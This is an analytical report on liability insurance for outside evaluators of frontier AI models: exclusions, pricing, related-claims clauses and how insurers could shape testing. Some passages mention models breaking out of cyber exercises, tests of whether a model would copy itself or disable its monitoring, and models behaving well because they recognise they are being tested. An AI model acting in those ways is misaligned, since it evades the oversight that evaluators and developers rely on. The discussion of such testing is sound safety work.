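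### The hospital case under a specimen policy

Suppose the evaluator has a policy for 2028 with an excess of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million per claim and $5 million in total for the year. Defence costs count toward the limit. The retroactive date is 1 January 2025. The policy covers "testing and evaluation of AI models for others for a fee" and excludes bodily injury.

If the client paid the evaluator to test the model, the work is an insured professional service. Some E&O policies insure only paid work, so they might not cover evaluations by a nonprofit like METR, which takes no money from AI companies. METR would need a policy whose definition of professional services includes unpaid evaluations.

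The claim also meets the policy's timing requirements, though only just. The evaluator made its mistake in March 2027, after the retroactive date, and the hospital group sued in February 2028, during the policy period. But suppose an employee discovered the faulty time limit in November 2027 and told the director. The evaluator would then have known that a claim was likely when it renewed its insurance in January, and the 2028 insurer could refuse to pay. Many claims-made policies let the insured report such a problem before anyone sues, so that the policy in force at the time of the report applies to any later claim. The evaluator should therefore have reported the faulty time limit to its 2027 insurer in November.

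The mistake is ordinary negligence. Nobody intended to mislead the client, so the fraud exclusion does not apply. If the evaluator had promised in its contract to reimburse the developer for any loss caused by the model, the insurer could refuse to pay that part of the claim because the evaluator took on the liability voluntarily.

The remaining questions are about the exclusions and the limit. Suppose the evaluator spends $1.2 million defending the hospital group's claim and settles it for $6 million, and spends $300,000 defending the family's claim and settles it for $1 million. The total is $8.5 million. Both claims result from the same bad report, so they count as one claim under the policy.

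| Wording of the policy | Insurer pays if both sue (cost: $8.5 million) | Insurer pays if only the family sues (cost: $1.3 million) |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion for injury, damage or AI | $5 million | $1.2 million |
| Excludes bodily injury | $5 million | $0 |
| Also excludes property damage, and a court counts the shutdown as property damage | $0 | $0 |
| Excludes AI in Berkley's terms | $0 | $0 |

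If the hospital group and the family both sue, the bodily injury exclusion doesn't change the total the insurer pays, because the hospital group's claim alone uses up the policy limit. The evaluator still has to pay $3.5 million itself, which would probably force a nonprofit with thirty staff to close. If only the family sues, the exclusion determines whether the insurer pays almost all of the claim or none of it.

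These figures assume that the exclusion is clear and the insurer is right to rely on it. An insurer that is unsure whether it has to pay will often fund the defence while reserving the right not to pay a settlement. A funded defence can be worth a lot to a small organisation, even if the policy pays for nothing else.

The same mistake may also affect more than one report. If the evaluator used the faulty time limit on five developers' models and three of them later cause losses, somebody has to decide whether the losses count as one claim or three. Francis-Pike and colleagues describe this as a hard question when an AI tool repeats an error. If the losses count as one claim, the evaluator pays a single excess. Counting them as three would increase the payout only if the policy's yearly limit is higher than its limit per claim, and in the specimen policy it isn't.

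### A false alarm

Now suppose the evaluator made the opposite mistake and reported that a harmless model was above the developer's cyber threshold. The developer postponed the launch by three weeks, then found the error and sued for $40 million in lost sales.

Without an AI exclusion, the specimen policy suits this claim much better. Nobody was hurt, nothing was damaged, and the claimant is a client complaining about professional work. The evaluator's contract may also limit what the developer can recover, which would protect the insurer as well as the evaluator. If the contract caps the evaluator's liability at its $300,000 fee, and the defence costs $400,000, the insurer pays $600,000 after the excess.

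An AI exclusion could still prevent payment. Under a short "arising out of" clause, the evaluator could argue that the loss came from a model that nobody was using, since the complaint is that the developer did not release it. Berkley's wording makes that argument harder because the evaluator's report was a statement about AI. Berkley's clause appears to leave an AI evaluator with no cover for the most ordinary kind of professional dispute, which would be an odd result.

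### Policies that expressly cover AI

Affirmative AI cover is insurance that explicitly covers certain AI-related losses. It is the obvious option for buyers whose other policies exclude those losses, and the market for it has grown quickly. CSIS describes several products. Insurance Innovation Reporter's *Counterpart Expands AI Coverage in Liability Products* describes one for small professional firms, and Insurance Times' *Hiscox UK enhances technology insurance with explicit AI claims coverage* reports one for British technology businesses.

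| Product | Intended customer | What it covers | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A business with a defined AI deployment | The model performing below an agreed level | None given |
| Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates | A business exposed to AI failures | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Testudo | A medium-sized or large company that deploys generative AI | Lawsuits over that AI | None given |
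| AXA XL endorsement | A company that develops or deploys its own generative model | Poisoned data, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act | None given |
| Counterpart | A small business that buys professional liability insurance | Errors and bias from AI tools | None given |
| Hiscox UK | A technology business | AI-related claims | None given |

None of these descriptions lists AI evaluators or auditors as customers. CSIS also doesn't mention evaluators when it describes the AI cover that the insurer CFC added to seven of its products in June 2026, or the policies of up to $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. An insurer might still agree to cover an evaluator, but no product on the market seems to be designed for one.

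Most of the products insure a company against failures of its own AI. Under Munich Re's policy, for example, the insurer and the customer might agree that a fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If the detector catches fewer, the policy pays the customer, even if an evaluator measured the 95%. Munich Re could then try to recover its money from the evaluator if the measurement was careless. More affirmative cover for AI companies may therefore lead to more lawsuits against their evaluators.

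Counterpart's product looks closest to what an evaluator needs. It adds AI cover to "miscellaneous professional liability", a type of policy for professions too small to have their own, and it expressly includes misclassifications in AI-assisted risk assessments. If an evaluator's AI grader wrongly marked a dangerous answer as safe, the error might count as such a misclassification. A human tester's mistake would have to come under the ordinary professional liability part of the same policy. But Counterpart designed the product for small firms that use AI for marketing, customer service and research. An evaluator that described its work on biological weapons in its application would probably face many questions and might be refused.

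Many evaluators call themselves technology businesses, and the Hiscox clause could suit them, but they would need to check that "AI-related claims" includes claims about a client's AI. Fenwick warns that some affirmative clauses narrow cover because they pay only for the situations they list. A policy that once did not mention AI and now covers "errors in content generated by the insured's AI tools" may protect an evaluator less than before, even though the insurer can truthfully advertise it as AI cover.

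Policy limits may be a smaller obstacle than policy wording. If no exclusions had applied, Armilla's $25 million limit would have covered everything in the specimen hospital case almost three times over. It would cover only a small part of the claims from an accident with hundreds of victims.

### What evaluators do now

Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually give outside assessors access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. So there is little evidence about how many frontier evaluators have liability caps or have promised to indemnify a developer, or about which ones carry insurance and what it excludes. A developer that can influence the timing, scope and publication of an evaluation can presumably influence the liability terms too.

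Standard liability caps may not work well for evaluators. Technology contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, limit its liability to twelve months of the customer's payments. If an evaluator charges no fee, a cap based on fees would be zero, and a court might be reluctant to enforce that after a serious mistake. A modest fixed cap, such as $100,000, would be easier to defend.

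The same formula can hurt an evaluator that needs to claim against the developer. Suppose a model escapes during a test because the developer gave the evaluator wrong information about its capabilities, and the owner of a hacked server sues the evaluator. Under terms like OpenAI's standard ones, the evaluator could recover no more than twelve months of its payments to the developer, which would be zero if its access was free. An evaluator should make sure that a special evaluation agreement replaces those terms.

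Disclaimers are cheaper than insurance and every evaluator should use them, although, as the Trustwave litigation showed, they give only limited protection.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith auditing, while avoiding a liability gap. Only auditors that followed established best practices would be protected. That condition is sensible, but hard to apply until the field agrees on what best practice is. The 2026 paper has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, which all stand to gain from less liability.

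The paper also asks governments to decide quickly whether to approve insurers' requests to exclude AI. It says that when governments buy AI, they should require frontier developers to have explicit AI cover. Governments could easily extend that requirement to the evaluators they rely on, which would give insurers a reason to write a policy for evaluators.

Until such a policy exists, an evaluator's most practical option is to ask for a manuscript endorsement, which is an individually negotiated clause. Wording like this would deal with most of the problems above: "No exclusion relating to artificial intelligence, bodily injury or property damage applies to claims arising from the insured's testing or evaluation of AI models developed by others, whether or not for a fee." Asking costs nothing, and if the insurer refuses, the evaluator would at least know before its next contract that it is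 working without cover.

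## How would an insurer set the price and the limit?

An insurer covering an AI evaluator would estimate the claims it expects to pay, then add its costs, a profit and a charge for uncertainty. The charge for uncertainty could be large, because nobody has a useful record of claims against evaluators. Choosing the limit is even harder, because most years would probably bring no claims, but one faulty test method could undermine every report the evaluator wrote that year.

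### The formula

Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, describe an insurer that expects each customer to cost $180 in claims and $20 in fixed expenses. A further 15% of the premium goes on costs that rise with the premium, and the insurer wants 5% as profit. The $200 therefore has to be 80% of the premium, so the premium is $250. Treating every expense as a share of the premium gives a simpler formula:

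premium = expected covered loss ÷ (1 − share of premium for expenses and profit)

Suppose an evaluator does 20 evaluations a year, each with a 0.5% chance of a claim that costs $2 million, including legal fees. The expected loss is 20 × 0.5% × $2 million, or $200,000 a year. If expenses and profit take 35% of the premium, the insurer charges $200,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $308,000.

The insurer must also hold capital in case of a bad year. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2018), a professional body for actuaries, says a price should provide for all the costs of transferring a risk, and capital is one of them. If the insurer sets aside $1.5 million for this policy and its investors want a 10% annual return on that money, it needs another $150,000 a year.

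### When the chance of a claim is a guess

Nobody knows whether the true chance is 0.5%. At 0.1%, the formula gives a premium of about $62,000, and at 2% it gives $1.23 million.

An insurer would have to wait a long time for claims data to show how risky an evaluator is. If each evaluation had a 0.1% chance of leading to a claim, the evaluator would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one. That chance falls to 37% if the risk per evaluation is 0.5%, and to 2% if the risk is 2%. Ten years without a claim would therefore nearly rule out the 2% risk but barely help the insurer choose between 0.1% and 0.5%, and testing methods would have changed completely by then.

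Uncertainty can raise the price even if the insurer adds no extra charge for caution. An insurer that thinks 0.1% and 2% are equally likely should use their average, 1.05%, which gives a premium of about $646,000.

Insurers seem to charge more when the probability of a loss is uncertain. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked US insurance professionals to price cover for homes at risk of flood, hurricane or fire. In one version, two risk-modelling firms agreed that the chance of damage was 1%. In another, both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in a third, one firm estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, the insurers wanted 25% to 30% more in the two uncertain versions than in the first. For floods and hurricanes, they charged more when the firms disagreed than when both gave the same range.

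Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) earlier found, in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, that actuaries pricing a computer maker's warranty also suggested considerably higher prices when the probabilities were unclear. Both studies used hypothetical cases, and competition might push real prices down.

Adding 30% to the expected loss in the invented example raises the premium from $308,000 to $400,000. An insurer would probably charge more, because the top of the evaluator's range is 20 times the bottom, compared with four times in the experiment, and experts would surely disagree about where in the range the true value lies.

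### Pricing a profession with no claims history

Actuaries usually price a new product by borrowing data from similar ones. For an AI evaluator, they might look at cybersecurity assessors, product certifiers or financial auditors. They then combine the borrowed figure with the customer's own record, using a method called credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × related record

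Z is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the customer's own record becomes more informative. Suppose an evaluator has had no claims in three years, the related profession has a claim rate of 0.5%, and the actuary sets Z at 0.1. The estimated claim rate is then 0.45%, so the clean record cuts the premium only from $308,000 to $277,000.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to driverless cars, estimating the risk in a new city from the record in other cities and how similar the driving conditions are. Deciding which profession an AI evaluator resembles is much harder. TÜV Rheinland faced claims from thousands of patients, whereas Trustwave faced a handful of large claims from businesses. An actuary would get very different prices depending on which kind of certifier's record they used.

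Claims-made policies make the guess less risky because the actuary doesn't have to forecast as far ahead, as Werner and Modlin explain. The insurer can also raise the price at renewal or refuse to renew.

The most detailed recent work on pricing AI liability concerns AI agents, not the organisations that test them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, multiply the likely cost of an incident by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI. They adjust the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once, then divide by one minus the profit margin. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and many of the co-authors work for insurers or brokers.)

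Trout and colleagues would use test results in place of the missing claims data. Ordinary performance tests give a rough probability of failure, and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) indicates how bad a failure could be. They argue that claims data would go out of date too quickly anyway, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

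Other researchers fill the gap differently. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates losses from an agent's observable behavior, where it works and how much its customers could lose. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, adds a separate charge for unusually large losses to the expected loss and expenses.

Pricing from test results only works if the tests are accurate. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article on the trade site Insurance Thought Leadership, argues that without independent evaluation of models, underwriters are pricing uncertainty instead of risk. The problem is even worse for an evaluator's own insurer, because hardly anyone checks the accuracy of evaluators' tests.

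### What an underwriter could find out

An underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, can still learn a lot by questioning the evaluator. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed checklist for describing AI evaluations, covers the testers' relevant experience, how much time they spent, how they were chosen and whether they have financial ties to the developer. The underwriter would also want to see the evaluator's contracts, including any liability caps, and a list of reports it has had to correct.

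The largest client's share of an evaluator's income matters too. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist evaluator would struggle to keep every client below that level.

Logs from past tests may be the most useful evidence. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes Apollo Research's observation that models that fail a test without tools often succeed with a better set-up. An underwriter who read the logs in the hospital case might have noticed that many of the model's attempts ended only because time ran out. The level of access also matters, because an evaluator that saw only the finished product could have missed problems that deeper access would reveal.

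Because there are no claims data or agreed standards, an underwriter can check only whether an evaluator followed its own procedures, not whether those procedures were good enough.

Data on evaluators' error rates are also scarce. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how easily users can trick models into giving harmful answers. Its automated graders judged 16.4% of hazardous answers safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates apply to single answers, while an evaluator's report may draw on thousands of answers and on human judgement.

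Human experts can be unreliable too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of AI models' responses on mental health. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 means perfect agreement. If experts disagree this much, both sides in a lawsuit can find a respectable expert witness, and the insurer should expect to pay for a long case.

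To set a price, an insurer would need more than a reliable error rate for whole reports, because most wrong reports probably harm nobody. If 5% of reports are wrong and one wrong report in ten leads to a claim, the chance of a claim per evaluation is 0.5%, as in the invented example. An insurer could measure the 5% by paying a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the work. Brundage and colleagues likewise propose tracking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The one-in-ten figure depends on criminals, courts and what developers do with the reports, so an insurer can't measure it by testing the evaluator.

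### Why careful evaluators might drop out

An insurer that can't tell careful evaluators from careless ones has to charge them the same price. Suppose half the evaluators have a 0.1% chance of a claim per evaluation and the other half have a 0.9% chance. The average is 0.5%, so everyone pays $308,000. The careful evaluators have good reason to think their cover is worth only about $62,000, and many will go without it, a problem economists call adverse selection. If they all leave, the insurer has to charge the rest $554,000.

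*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) mathematically models a related problem among professional firms that rely on AI. Some firms keep their staff skilled enough to catch the AI's mistakes, and they can signal this to clients by promising to pay if something goes wrong. In the model, when an insurer prices the whole profession as one class, the skilled firms subsidise the others. A bigger insurance policy helps clients tell the firms apart over a wider range of jobs only if the insurer inspects the firms. In Bauer's numerical example, the skilled firm's share of the gains from signalling rises from 49% with no inspection to 97% with full inspection.

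If Bauer is right, an evaluator that advertises a $25 million policy has proved little about its quality unless the insurer examined its work first.

Adverse selection should be a smaller problem among notified bodies, because nearly all of them have to be insured. The careful ones can't go without insurance, although they can buy the smallest policy their authority will accept.

### One faulty method, twenty bad reports

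The example has so far assumed that each claim has a separate cause. But evaluators reuse their methods, so one flaw can affect many reports. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty method undermines all 20 reports, and that each report then leads to a $2 million claim. The total loss would be $40 million.

If the policy has a total limit of $10 million, the shared flaw adds 1% × $10 million, or $100,000, to the insurer's expected loss, before accounting for any overlap with other claims. The premium rises from $308,000 to about $462,000. If the flaw occurs, $30 million remains unpaid. The evaluator is very unlikely to have that much, so the people who were harmed would bear most of the loss.

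Shared methods do fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using a standard coding test because models may have seen its tasks or answers in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look less capable than it is and could contribute to a false clearance. Others accepted incomplete solutions, which could contribute to a false alarm. OpenAI says it uses results from tests like these in its safety decisions.

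Insurers call it accumulation when one cause produces many losses that they must cover at once. An insurer that sold $10 million policies to ten evaluators could owe $100 million if all ten relied on the same broken test. It might also insure businesses that use the model those evaluators cleared. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a mistake about one popular model could lead to claims under many policies.

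### One claim or twenty?

Many policies contain a related-claims clause, also called an aggregation clause, which treats connected claims as one. Suppose the evaluator's policy pays up to $2 million per claim and $10 million in total. The insurer pays $10 million if the 20 claims count separately, but only $2 million if they count as one, which leaves $38 million unpaid. The clause also cuts the insurer's expected loss from the shared flaw from $100,000 to $20,000, so the cover should be cheaper.

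The UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017) shows how hard these clauses are to apply. Investors lost money on two failed holiday resorts, one in Turkey and one in Morocco, and sued the developers' solicitors for more than £10 million. The solicitors' insurer, AIG, had agreed to pay up to £3 million per claim. Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly* explains that the solicitors might have been facing one claim, two or 214.

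The policy treated claims as one if they arose from similar mistakes "in a series of related matters or transactions". On the facts then available, the court grouped the claims by resort because investors in the same resort had shared a project and a trust. This left two claims, with a maximum payment of £6 million.

Under the same wording, an AI evaluator could argue that reports for 20 unconnected developers are not related transactions. But the clause also combined claims arising from "one act or omission". If an engineer set a faulty time limit in software that every test used, the insurer would have a good argument that the resulting claims all arose from one act and count as one claim.

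Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies state what connects a group of losses, such as errors caused by the same bad dataset. An evaluator's policy could specify whether mistakes caused by the same testing tool count as one claim, so that both sides know this before anyone is hurt.

### Small fees and large losses

Suppose the evaluator in the example charges $100,000 per evaluation, or $2 million a year. The basic premium of $308,000 is about 15% of its income. If the insurer assumes a 2% chance of a claim instead, the premium rises to more than 60% of income, which few organisations could afford. The $40 million loss from a shared flaw equals 20 years of fees.

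Insurers often use a customer's revenue to measure its exposure. Trout and colleagues consider this crude for companies that use AI, and it is even cruder for evaluators. A nonprofit that tests models for free would appear to have almost no exposure, even if hundreds of millions of people used the models it cleared. The number of reports and the number of people using the tested models would probably be better measures.

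### What could "appropriate" cover mean?

Suppose a notified body, which must have "appropriate" insurance, has the same risks as the invented evaluator. If its claims all had separate causes, a total limit of $4 million would be enough in all but about one year in 7,500, because exceeding it would take three claims in one year. But the shared flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing a $40 million loss, ten times that limit.

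These are the premiums for three possible limits, assuming that the 20 claims count separately and ignoring overlap and the charges for uncertainty and capital:

| Total limit | Yearly premium | Unpaid if the shared flaw occurs |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $369,000 | $36 million |
| $10 million | $462,000 | $30 million |
| $40 million | $923,000 | $0 |

Raising the limit from $4 million to $10 million barely changes how often the policy is too small. It only reduces the shortfall in the one year in a hundred when the shared flaw occurs.

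A notifying authority could defensibly read "appropriate" as cover for everything except a one-in-50-year loss, and accept a limit of $2 million. It could also defensibly choose one in 200 years, the standard EU rules set for insurers' own capital, but it would then have to require $40 million.

An authority would do better to start from a realistic disaster, such as a flaw in one test method that affects a year's certificates, and ask how much of the loss the policy would pay. It should check the per-claim limit and the related-claims clause as well as the total limit. A policy with a €10 million total limit might pay only €2 million if that is its per-claim limit and the clause treats all the resulting claims as one.

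An evaluator might not be able to buy a $40 million limit at any price. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's $50 million policy would be large enough, but it is not designed for evaluators, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that the company ties it to an audit.

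## How could exclusions and premiums change the way AI is evaluated?

Insurers could make AI evaluations more careful and better documented, but they could also steer evaluators away from open-ended tests and the most dangerous subjects. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already ties its cover for AI agents to an audit. An evaluator's insurer could set similar conditions, and a developer's insurer could decide which tests the developer needs. Evaluators' insurance policies are rarely public, so the effects on their methods are mostly predictions for now.

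### Conditions that name a standard

An insurer might cover an evaluator only if the evaluator follows a named testing standard. In the hospital case, the evaluator's cyber test went wrong because the model ran out of time. If a standard had required eight hours per task and a review of every attempt that ended early, the evaluator would probably have found the mistake before writing its report. After a loss, the standard would also help a court decide what a careful evaluator does.

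The eight-hour rule would work until a model needed two days to succeed. An evaluator that allowed two days would test the model better but depart from the standard, and the insurer might refuse a later claim for that reason, depending on the policy's wording. A cautious evaluator would stop at eight hours and truthfully report that the model had failed. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. An insurer could avoid most of this problem by accepting any documented method that is at least as demanding as the standard.

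### Discounts for repeatable tests

A fixed test is easier for an insurer to check than an expert's opinion. Suppose an evaluator tests a model's knowledge of dangerous biology with 500 fixed questions graded by software, and also pays two virologists to spend two weeks trying to get harmful help from the model. Anyone with access to the same model can rerun the questions and should get nearly the same score, but two other virologists might get quite different results.

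If an insurer took 15% off the $308,000 premium in the earlier example for documented, repeatable tests, the evaluator would save about $46,000 a year. That would give it a good reason to keep logs, record which version of the model it tested and write down the pass mark before seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same practices, and compare setting the criteria in advance with pre-registration in science, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results.

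But an evaluator that dropped the virologists would save their fees and part of the premium, and its reports might look more rigorous. Fixed questions can't reveal a kind of help that nobody thought to ask about. They also lose their value if a developer trains its model on them, deliberately or not. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, roughly that people judged by a measure will improve the measure instead of the thing it stands for. They consider loosely structured red teaming essential for finding new weaknesses.

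A better premium discount would reward good records, whatever the evaluation method. Virologists testing a model, for example, could log every prompt they tried, so that the insurer could judge their effort even if nobody could repeat the test exactly.

### Exclusions for the most dangerous subjects

An insurer that fears a pandemic may exclude every claim connected with biological weapons. Evaluators could still test whether a model helps a beginner grow a virus, but they would have no cover for that work. Many would probably stop, leaving the tests to developers' own staff, government institutes, and outside organisations with either large reserves or no assets to lose.

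If an evaluator stopped testing for biological risks because its insurance excluded them, readers of its reports might not notice. The evaluator could still truthfully write "We found no dangerous capabilities." Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the risks it left out and explain why. It would be awkward for an evaluator to give lack of insurance as the reason, which might put some useful pressure on insurers to cover the testing.

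Exclusions can also make testing safer. After models broke out of cyber exercises in 2026, an insurer could reasonably refuse to cover any exercise connected to the live internet, or require a second engineer to check the barriers first. Either condition would protect other people's computers, but cutting off the internet would also make the exercise less realistic, because a criminal's model could download tools and look up newly published vulnerabilities. A model that fails in the sealed exercise might succeed with internet access, so the evaluator could wrongly clear it.

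Tests for loss of control have the same problem. To learn whether a model would copy itself to another server or switch off its monitoring, an evaluator has to give it a fairly convincing opportunity. An insurer would prefer an obviously simulated server, since nothing can escape from it. But a model that recognises the simulation may behave well only because it is being tested.

### Scores instead of judgements

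A judgement such as "This model would not let an unskilled criminal break into a hospital" is much easier to sue over than a narrow finding such as "The model solved 3 of our 40 hacking tasks." An underwriter who read an evaluator's past reports might well ask the evaluator to report only the scores.

Readers are less likely to mistake a score for a guarantee, and another evaluator can check it. An insurer could also offset pressure from the client. Developers would like to hear that their models are safe, and Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need developers' goodwill to get access to future models, which could tempt them to soften criticism. An insurer's caution could counter this because the insurer would rather the evaluator didn't promise that a model is safe.

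But someone still has to interpret a result of 3 out of 40. If the evaluator won't, the developer will, and the developer has the most to gain from a reassuring answer. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state an overall conclusion clearly, along with the auditor's reasoning and reservations. METR's view that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case about automated research was a judgement of this sort, which a table of scores would not have conveyed.

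### Disclaimers

Insurers will usually want disclaimers too, and a specific one can be useful. In a test for deception, an evaluator might write that the model said it was probably being tested in 30 of 200 conversations, so its good behaviour in those conversations proves little. The evaluator could also say when the result expires. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those are no longer met, for instance because the developer has changed the model.

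A lawyer protecting the insurer is more likely to draft two pages of standard warnings for every report. Readers learn nothing about a particular model from a warning that is equally true of any other. The remark about the 30 conversations could end up on page 14, among general statements about limits on damages and the pace of AI development. The general warnings may not help the insurer much either, since Trustwave's warnings did not cancel its promise to do professional work.

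### Admitting a mistake

Claims-made policies usually require prompt notice of a likely claim, and many liability policies forbid the insured to admit fault without the insurer's consent. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a bug in its automated grader has been marking successful answers in a biology test as failures. It used the grader on models from five developers, all of which are now on sale. The safest course is to tell the five developers the same day.

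The duty to notify helps by giving an evaluator a financial reason to keep track of its errors and tell somebody about them, since it may lose its cover if it conceals the bug. But it may have to tell the insurer first, and the insurer's lawyer may want to approve the wording of any correction, which could take weeks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a similar problem after cyberattacks. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes don't want investigators to record or share which safeguards were in place, because the information could come up in a lawsuit.

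Policy renewal creates a worse incentive because the evaluator has to declare known problems but not bugs it never looked for, so rechecking old tests can cost it money. An insurer could fix much of this by adding a sentence to the policy that lets the evaluator send factual corrections to anyone at risk without asking the insurer first. The insurer might also pay for the rechecks, since a developer that learns about a bug early can add safeguards before anyone is hurt and sues.

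### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that sets terms like these does some of a regulator's work. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do this well. Like regulators, insurers have to estimate how much harm an activity causes and decide which precautions are worthwhile. They can charge careless customers more, inspect them, make them pay part of each loss or refuse to cover them. US car insurers went further, developing crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did and lobbying for compulsory airbags.

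Insurance can also make customers less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts outweigh it, so that people with insurance cause less harm than they would without it. (Trout works for AIUC, though the company did not fund the research.)

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz gave a sceptical reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but point to many cases in which insurers did little about moral hazard, failed to cooperate with one another or charged too little to win customers. Some insurers encouraged customers to comply only superficially or to hide information.

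Insurers might do this because a liability insurer loses money when its customer owes damages, not whenever its customer causes harm. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurers than Abraham and Schwarcz, calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. A company can reduce its liability by destroying the records of its negligence, without making anyone safer. An evaluator can legally do something similar by writing longer disclaimers, avoiding judgements and not rechecking its old work. An insurer that only wanted fewer successful lawsuits would welcome all of these.

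The evidence on whether insurers reduce harm is mixed. One US study that Trout cites followed drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and they became a further 30% safer under monitoring. Another study found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Researchers have also found no conclusive evidence that accidents are more common in US states where injured drivers claim from their own insurers than in states where they sue the other driver.

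Insurance for companies looks less promising. According to studies that Trout cites, insurers of company directors often failed to take steps that would have limited misconduct. Insurers covering employers against discrimination claims focused on teaching them to avoid lawsuits rather than on improving workplaces.

None of these studies is about auditors. The 30% improvement probably doesn't carry over to evaluators, because an insurer can't easily record how hard they tried to make a model succeed the way it can record how hard a driver brakes. Brundage and colleagues also find little evidence on how well auditors work when they are paid by an insurer or regulator rather than by the company they audit.

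### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because insurers had to judge complicated computer systems that attackers were constantly probing. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure to cyberattacks. (Schwarcz also co-wrote the sceptical article with Abraham, so these are not two independent verdicts.)

The insurers began with very little data. US companies had to disclose breaches of personal data but kept most other attacks secret, so early policies covered mainly data breaches. Insurers later built up their own records, but attackers changed their methods. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

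Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They usually rely on long questionnaires, which can establish that a company uses encryption but often miss whether it was set up properly. Insurers therefore base most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security may save nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers avoid better inspections for fear of annoying customers, who could switch to a less demanding competitor.

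Evaluators could easily end up with the same kind of questionnaire. An insurer can get a yes-or-no answer about whether an evaluator keeps logs of its tests, but not about whether it gave the model a fair chance to succeed. A wrong answer to the second question caused the false clearance in the hospital case. An insurer that asked only about logs would charge the careless evaluator the same price as everyone else.

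Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which precautions work best. These accounts could both be right, since insurers seem able to spread a simple precaution that they can check, but less able to discover which precautions matter.

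Standard cyber precautions would do little against AI incidents, so an insurer that reused its cyber questionnaire for AI evaluators would mostly ask about the wrong things. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports on an analysis by Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk. She examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber precaution would have helped in 329 of them (92%). In the other 28, such precautions would have helped only partly. A chatbot that invents a legal citation, for example, does so without anyone breaking in. Kenneally coded the incidents herself and has a commercial interest in the result, but the finding is plausible.

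Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers could do better with AI risks that are frequent and visible, such as driverless car crashes. For other AI risks, they want governments to require companies to report incidents, so that insurers and regulators can eventually learn from them.

### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for companies that sell AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds. AIUC's Rune Kvist compared the idea to car insurance in an interview with Fortune (2025). Drivers get better rates for cars with airbags, and companies whose agents pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better insurance terms.

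AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international body of financial regulators, reproduces the 15 July 2026 version, which contains 51 requirements, some optional.

| Part of AIUC-1 | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders try to manipulate the agent with hostile inputs |
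| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful answers at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outsiders test for invented answers at least every three months |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Set up or document safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks |

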